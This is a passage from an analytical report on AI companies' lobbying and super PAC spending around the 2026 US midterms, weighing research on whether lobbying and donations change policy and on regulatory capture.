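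The evidence supports the first half of that judgment better than the second. Jobs and Democracy spent 81 percent of its money on Bores, who lost in June. The Public First network as a whole spent 57 percent of its federal candidate money on his race. Stan, citing Fortune's tally, also reported that most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Public First did well by the number of its candidates who won in November, but not by where its money went over the whole election cycle.

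Hashim did not think AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026) gave it more weight, arguing in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped fuel Democratic victories. The ballot measures are the clearest evidence of that anger. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41, according to Stan. A Senate race is much harder to interpret, because a vote for Andrews could also be a vote against Trump or about the cost of living. Democrats gained in so many states, including Kansas and Texas, that a national swing against the president's party is the simpler explanation for most of those gains.

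### Wins in safe seats

A political group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. Leading the Future's founders modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC network for the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake reported that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Even if it had lost all 18, its win rate would have been 80 percent.

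*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the crypto and AI groups combined. Most of the races they entered were for safe seats, but they lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The AI groups took fewer risks in the general election than Fairshake did. Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

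Whether a candidate wins or loses does not prove whether the spending had an effect. Advertising might have moved a few thousand votes in a race lost by many more, and a winning candidate might have won without it. The best evidence would come from comparing similar races with and without the spending, but these groups choose races partly because they expect to win them, so the races they skip make a poor comparison.

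The money most plausibly mattered in primaries. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and a modest sum can have a large effect in a crowded field. Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober through late February and accounted for nearly half of all advertising for him in the primary. He won the Republican nomination.

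A group's spending on a sure winner can also serve the same purpose as lobbying, because the winner may be readier to meet the donor's lobbyists and may fear the group's opposition next time. White argued that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from that fear, which their losses had weakened. Hashim expected members to fear the AI industry's groups less too, and even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank, enough to threaten someone in a 2028 primary.

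### Investigations after the election

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Robert Garcia, the California Democrat in line to chair the House Oversight Committee, said on election night, "Lawyer up." Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts that investigations by several committees will cover AI and data centers. Incoming chairs can send letters now, but subpoenas will probably have to wait until committees adopt their rules early in the year.

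WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question the Commerce Department about chip exports and the Defense Department about how its dealings with AI companies affected its buying decisions. Lawmakers may also ask companies how they test models before release, and about financial ties to the administration, such as donations to the White House ballroom. This gives AI companies a reason to be careful about lobbying that worked well under the Republicans, because a private understanding with a cabinet secretary can become the subject of a hearing.

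Nvidia has the most immediate problem. Its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, about a week after he resigned, and said it had received input from senior levels of the US government. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Some Republicans objected as well. Senator John Curtis of Utah wanted to know who in the government had given the input and what they told the board. House committees had already scheduled an interview with Huang for December 1.

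Law360's *Firms Gear Up For Expected Surge In Congressional Probes* (2026) reported in October that Washington law firms had been expanding their congressional investigations teams all year. Much of the work on these investigations will not count as lobbying, because the LDA exempts testimony to a committee and answers to a subpoena. A company's lobbying total could therefore stay flat in 2027 even if it spent more on dealing with Congress.

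OpenAI and Anthropic already had lobbyists with Democratic ties. Any hiring in response to the midterm results will take time to show up in public records, because a firm that started work on November 16 had until December 31 to register.

### The bills expected in January

Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). They had not agreed on what the bills should contain. In October, Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) described competing proposals and a fear that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress took over.

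Hashim expects a law in the first few months of 2027 that goes further than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It might require the government to test and approve the most powerful models, and preempt fewer state laws. Trahan argued on December 1 that voters had backed rules for AI and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). She has an obvious interest in reading the election that way, but Hashim bases his forecast on the size of the new majority, not on what voters wanted.

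Even with 55 Senate seats, Democrats need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump can veto any bill that passes, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from his administration. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans if everyone votes and all Democrats agree. Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign a bill, and that AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid angering Congress. Even if Congress passes nothing over Trump's objection, it could use hearings to press companies into voluntary commitments.

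### What the January filings will show

Lobbying reports for October to December are due on January 20, 2027. The fairest comparison is with the same months of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each spent less than $900,000. Anthropic's total for 2026 will be a record, because it spent more in the first six months than in all of 2025.

A higher total would not by itself show that companies were responding to the election. The quarter began a month before the vote, and it also includes the companies' request for an antitrust exemption and the crisis at Nvidia. New registrations will be more useful because each gives the date the work began and lists the lobbyists' earlier government jobs. They will show whether several AI companies hired former aides to the incoming Democratic chairs in the weeks after November 3.

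The campaign spending totals are not yet final. The year-end reports that super PACs file with the FEC by January 31 should show how much Meta's committees spent and how much each network has left for 2028. The donors to Public First Action and Build American AI will remain undisclosed unless the groups or the donors themselves name them.

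## What the lobbying achieved

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law, and the White House had given several technology companies much of what they asked for. Critics credit the companies' lobbyists with both. But a Congress that passes few bills on any subject and a president who already favored light regulation would probably have produced the same results even without the lobbying. Political scientists and economists have spent decades trying to separate the effects of lobbying from those of other causes, mostly in older industries.

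### Why influence is hard to measure

Companies tend to lobby more when they are in trouble. Nvidia lobbied more in the summer of 2025, during its fight over chip sales to China. If the most threatened companies lobby hardest and some of them lose anyway, a simple comparison of budgets with results can make lobbying look useless even where it helped.

Researchers can also overestimate the influence of donations. Kalla and Broockman (2016) point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that interest groups probably give money to politicians who share their views, and that politicians prefer to meet groups that share theirs. Donors would then get more meetings than non-donors even if no politician cared about donations.

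Anthropic and Nvidia lobbied for opposite policies on chip exports. If two such campaigns cancel out, policy does not change, even though each had an effect. Many successful campaigns also produce no policy change to count, because they are meant to keep a bill from getting a vote.

Disclosure forms also omit filers' positions on bills. Kim (2025) used language models to estimate interest groups' positions on bills in the seven Congresses from 2009 to the start of 2023. Such estimates can show which side a company was on, but not whether its lobbying changed the result.

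### Does the better-funded side win?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues from 1999 to 2002 and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. It chose the issues at random from those that Washington lobbyists were working on, which matters because researchers who pick their own cases tend to pick famous fights. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. The side with more lobbyists, larger donations and a bigger budget won only half the time, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine.

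One reason is that money is rarely all on one side. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that most sides in the study included both rich and poor groups. AI policy has had similar divisions. Steelmakers and other industrial users supported the change to the Ratepayer Protection Act that the Data Center Coalition opposed, and record labels lobby against AI developers on copyright.

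Baumgartner and his colleagues also found a strong bias toward leaving policy as it is. This limits what their result can show about money, because existing policy may already reflect what wealthy groups won years earlier. "It's not that money doesn't matter," Baumgartner told Endeavors.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page recorded the positions of leading interest groups and of the industries that lobbied most on a large set of questions from opinion polls. These positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did, according to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). Both this and the seemingly opposite finding by Baumgartner's team can be true, because Baumgartner's team compared the two sides of a lobbying fight, while Gilens and Page compared organized interests with the public. Organized groups could regularly beat the public even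 if the richer group seldom beat the poorer one.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) estimates how much influence a given amount of money buys. Kang identified 538 energy policies in bills before the 2007–2008 Congress and tracked each policy as it moved between bills. A solar tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but became law inside the 2008 bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, and 387 never reached the floor of either chamber.

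Kang could not see how much each company spent on each policy, because the forms give only one total. She therefore built a model in which companies spread their money sensibly, so that the last dollar they spend on a policy brings a dollar of expected benefit. Working backward from the companies' totals, she estimated that:

- lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points;
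- a group with no competition would have to spend $3 million or more to change a policy's chances by 1.2 points;
- opposing lobbies cancelled out about 20 percent of the direct effects;
- lobbying still earned an average return of 137 to 152 percent.

The return is high because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group that lobbied on it. At that value, a 1.2-point change is worth $6 million, twice its cost.

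Anthropic spent $3.13 million on all its federal lobbying in 2025. If Kang's estimates applied to AI, spending it all on one bill would have changed the bill's chances by little more than one percentage point. An outside observer could never detect that in a single vote, but it could still be a good investment for a company with billions of dollars at stake. The comparison is rough, because her data are almost twenty years old and cover a different industry. Her estimated returns also assume that companies spend rationally, and companies that lobby out of habit would earn less.

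Kang's *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015) covers only introduced policies. She notes that lobbying may also keep ideas from being introduced, so her results do not mean that a ban on lobbying would change little.

Some research finds much larger effects. Amy McKay traced health care lobbyists' donations and linked them to the lobbyists' clients. In *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*, an announcement by her own university, the University of Exeter, she called the result the strongest statistical evidence she had ever seen of lobbyists influencing legislation.

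### What clients pay lobbyists for

Clients might hire a senator's former aide as a lobbyist for their knowledge of a subject or for their connection to the senator. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by looking at what happens when the senator leaves office. The lobbyist knows as much about health care or taxes as before, but the revenue they bring in falls by 24 percent, apparently because clients had been paying for the connection. The drop is immediate and lasting, and it is larger if the senator was more senior.

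Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They treated campaign donations as a sign of which politicians a lobbyist knew. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defense committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician tended to start working on defense. Expertise also had some value, since politicians were more likely to have ties to lobbyists from the other party if those lobbyists were specialists. Clients paid extra for both connections and expertise, but more consistently for connections.

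Two of their other findings fit AI lobbying well. When an issue became important in Congress, generalists began to lobby on it, and specialists did not earn more. A quarter of federal lobbyists reported some AI work in 2025, and few of them can have been experts in it. Lobbyists also earned more when their party was in power. By July 2026 the largest share of OpenAI's outside lobbying went to Miller Strategies, which it had hired days after Trump's 2024 victory, and Anthropic's most prominent firm was the Trump-linked Ballard Partners, as Taffe reported.

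Donations can help a group reach senior people. In the summer of 2013, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organization that was asking 191 House offices, all of one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The emails were identical except that some, chosen at random, described the visitors as local campaign donors and the rest described them as local constituents. Donors did not get more meetings overall, but they met a member of Congress or a chief of staff in 12.5 percent of cases, compared with 2.4 percent for constituents.

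The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence of cause and effect, though the numbers are small, with eight of 64 offices in one group and three of 127 in the other. The experiment provides almost no evidence about legislation. Only nine members later cosponsored the bill, and the share was the same in both groups.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no such advantage for donors when they sent public records requests to city governments in five states. The two results do not really conflict, because the law requires officials to answer those requests, while members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

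Newer studies suggest that business leaders at least expect donations to be useful. *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* (Teso, 2025) tracked donations by about 400,000 corporate leaders over two decades. Their donations to a member of Congress rose by 11 percent when the member joined a committee that mattered to their company. According to *Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying* (2026), politicians who had received donations were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to be involved in bills on which the donors later lobbied. Donors may have influenced those politicians, or may be good at guessing who will work on a bill.

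Lobbyists seem to have less influence when they offer information without money or friendship. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators facts about real bills. The facts did not make legislators more likely to support the bills in public. In one of the experiments, a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same briefing, and support rose by about four percentage points. Legislators apparently found the information useful but discounted it when it came from a lobbyist. However, these lobbyists worked for veterans and colleges, and the experiments measured cosponsorships and tweets, which would not show whether a lobbyist had quietly got one sentence of a bill changed.

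### Regulatory capture and AI

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or legislature serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. Under this definition, a law that companies helped to write is not capture if it serves the public interest.

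Calling a rule captured under this definition requires some agreement about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different answers, including preventing harm, protecting privacy and encouraging innovation. People may therefore disagree about whether a light federal rule is good policy or a result of capture, depending on whether they care most about innovation or preventing harm.

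The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with academics, think tank staff, one current and one former congressional staffer, and other policy specialists. They asked how AI companies try to influence policy:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
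| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| The industry's prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Few worried mainly about the older kind of capture, in which large companies ask for heavy rules to keep out competitors. Most did not believe US policy was already captured. None of the experts worked at a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviews took place before most of the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying, so the answers describe an early stage.

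In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed and urge the public to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed readings of existing law. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that AI is a matter of national interest.

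The study is a useful catalog of tactics, but Wei and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs. A count of tactics also cannot show whether they worked. Under the study's definition, an executive's claim that a rule would kill innovation counts as capture only if it leads officials to adopt a worse policy.

Federal agencies have to consider written comments on the rules they propose, and companies could use the process to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less research and law than universities, governments and civil society groups did. The researchers conclude that the industry probably doesn't gain control of information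 through comments alone.

Their finding does not rule out influence by other routes, such as a chief executive calling the commerce secretary. The study also measured what commenters submitted, not what agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues cite separate research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

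*Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) notes that few studies directly examine lobbying of agencies while they write rules. Nearly all the better evidence on lobbying is about legislatures. This is a serious gap for AI, because most federal decisions that affected AI companies in 2026 came from the White House, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and FERC.

Some opponents of regulation instead see the risk of capture as an argument against new rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests, so hasty rules could protect those companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees less risk from technology companies, which it says have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. It predicts that other groups threatened by AI,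 such as lawyers, health care providers and media companies, would put pressure on a central AI regulator. AI companies' 2026 request for an antitrust exemption makes the paper's claim about technology companies less certain, though the companies were asking for permission to coordinate, not for rules that newcomers would have to meet.

### What companies asked for and what they got

The table lists the main requests of 2025 and 2026 and their results up to early December 2026.

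| What was sought, and by whom | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A federal override of state AI laws (OpenAI and others) | Congress passed none, but Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws | Republican senators objected; Trump favored one light national policy |
| Chip sales to China (Nvidia) | Trump allowed them; a November 2026 rule restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | Huang's access to Trump; the government's share of revenue; the scandal over Huang |
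| Two limits on the military's use of Claude (Anthropic) | The Pentagon still excluded Claude; one court ruled the wider ban unlawful | Judges decided, not lawmakers |
| An end to the June export order (Anthropic) | The Commerce Department lifted it after 18 days | New safeguards, test results and Anthropic's promises |
| A lighter review of new models (technology executives) | Trump signed a voluntary version with a shorter review | The administration's dislike of regulation; competition with China |
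| A ratepayer bill that did not single out data centers (Data Center Coalition) | The House passed the narrower bill; the Senate blocked it | Senate Democrats wanted a stricter law |
| An antitrust exemption (several AI companies) | No exemption | Officials suspected an attempt to limit competition |

The companies did worst when they needed Congress to pass something new. Neither the override of state laws nor the antitrust exemption became law, which is consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' findings. The companies did better when one person could decide. Trump could approve chip sales without a vote, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could withdraw his own order. Reported spending is a particularly poor guide to influence in those cases.

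The ratepayer bill shows how counting outcomes can overstate a lobbying group's influence. The Data Center Coalition opposed the final text, which did not become law, but the House had passed it almost unanimously and many senators thought it was too weak. The bill's failure would count as a win for the coalition, even though the coalition had persuaded almost nobody.

The failure of other AI bills is also weak evidence that lobbying worked, because few bills of any kind become law. Congress enacted only 4.1 percent of bills and joint resolutions in 2007 and 2008, according to Kang. Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by the fall of 2026, and at that rate about four would become law. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that the process might be slow.

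### The critics' case

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the FTC, told the Financial Times that the industry's lobbying led directly to loose guidelines in place of strict, enforceable rules, as Taffe reported. She acknowledged that the industry had failed to get Congress to block state laws. But very little else had changed in legislation, and she considered that a good quarter for the companies. She said they had lobbied for government support as well as against rules, according to PYMNTS.

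Kak's argument can hold even if the companies won few votes. There was no general federal AI law, so each month of inaction left them free to operate much as they liked. Nearly all of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned influence over the agenda, which would not appear in a list of defeated bills.

The best example for her side is probably Trump's order on testing new models, which became weaker after reported calls from technology leaders. Trump had been due to sign the stricter text, so his general dislike of regulation does not fully explain the change. But the influence came from a few well-connected people, and a larger lobbying budget may have had nothing to do with it.

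Issue One makes a broader argument, that money has bought technology executives access and protection. Its examples from 2026 include:

- seats for Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen on a White House AI advisory council;
- a White House intervention that spared Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety;
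- Meta's attempt to add legal immunity to a children's online safety bill.

These would be valuable favors, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment makes it plausible that donors get more access. But presidents also want advice from the heads of very large companies, and these men would probably be welcome at the White House even if their companies employed no lobbyists. Meta's attempt to influence the children's bill is the clearest case of lobbying in the list, but it doesn't show that the lobbying worked.

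Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action shares the concern that money outweighs public opinion. Data centers are a good test because public opinion on them is clear. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their area, according to Oprysko. Congress neither stopped construction nor required developers to pay for the grid upgrades they cause, which supports Steinhauser's view. Where voters could decide directly, they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Money seems to have outweighed public opinion most in Washington, where opposition to a local building site is hard to turn into a national law.

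### The companies' case

Companies and their lobbyists argue that officials need technical knowledge that mostly exists inside the industry. Wei and colleagues agree that this makes some industry participation desirable, especially in AI. For the June export order, for example, the comparison of Fable 5 with other models came from Anthropic's own tests.

The need for expert advice is a good reason for officials to talk to companies, but not to depend on them. Officials can check a company's claims about its products only if the government employs people who understand those products, as it does at the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Camp and colleagues' experiment also suggests that in-house expertise is useful, since legislators were more willing to use information from a neutral staffer. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and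 finding independent funding for AI research.

The other common defense is that companies would lose more by staying out than they spend on lobbying. A company has reason to respond when a rival lobbies for a rule that would hurt it. Each company's spending can then be sensible even if much of the total is wasted because the two sides' efforts partly cancel out. Bruce Mehlman, whose firm earned more from AI-related lobbying than any other in early 2026, told Oprysko that no issue in more than two decades had attracted greater bipartisan interest from policymakers. Judging by the number of bills and executive orders, his claim was at most a slight exaggeration.

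The record totals also include fees from the many new clients who only wanted contracts or information, which weakens any argument that directly links the size of the budgets to the weakness of the rules.

Anthropic also says that it lobbies for some regulation, and its public positions support this claim. It opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, endorsed California's AI safety law, and supported the Biden administration's limits on chip exports while asking for tighter ones. Given its arguments about China, it seems to have favored the AI OVERWATCH Act too, though its lobbying form does not confirm this.

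None of these positions would have hurt Anthropic much. It already published much of what a transparency law requires, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Its support for a legal power to block unsafe releases, which it repeated on the day it lost two products, is stronger evidence of sincerity. A federal bill that placed a real burden on Anthropic, such as the twice-yearly audits in the draft Great American AI Act, would be a harder test of that sincerity. Even if Anthropic supported such a bill, critics who accuse it of seeking regulatory capture could reply that a rich lab can afford audits more easily than a start-up.

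### Lobbying by AI-safety groups

Issue One's totals cover only companies and trade associations, so they exclude the nonprofits that lobby for stricter AI rules. These nonprofits probably account for a small share of all AI lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The other 15 percent worked for all other kinds of clients, including these nonprofits. In 2025, software and services companies alone accounted for 30 percent of AI lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*.

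Tax law is one reason for the imbalance. A charity that uses the tax code's spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. Anthropic spent almost twice that in the second quarter of 2026. Nonprofits that are not charities have no such limit, but gifts to them are not tax-deductible.

Supporters of stricter rules have put far more money into persuading voters than into lobbying. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by June 2026, more than twenty times Anthropic's lobbying budget for the first half of the year. Some of that $80 million came from Anthropic.

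The safety groups' record in Congress is similar to the companies'. Civil society groups helped defeat the ten-year moratorium in 2025, but that only required blocking a proposal. Their main request, that developers be required to test the most powerful models before release, needs Congress to pass a new law.
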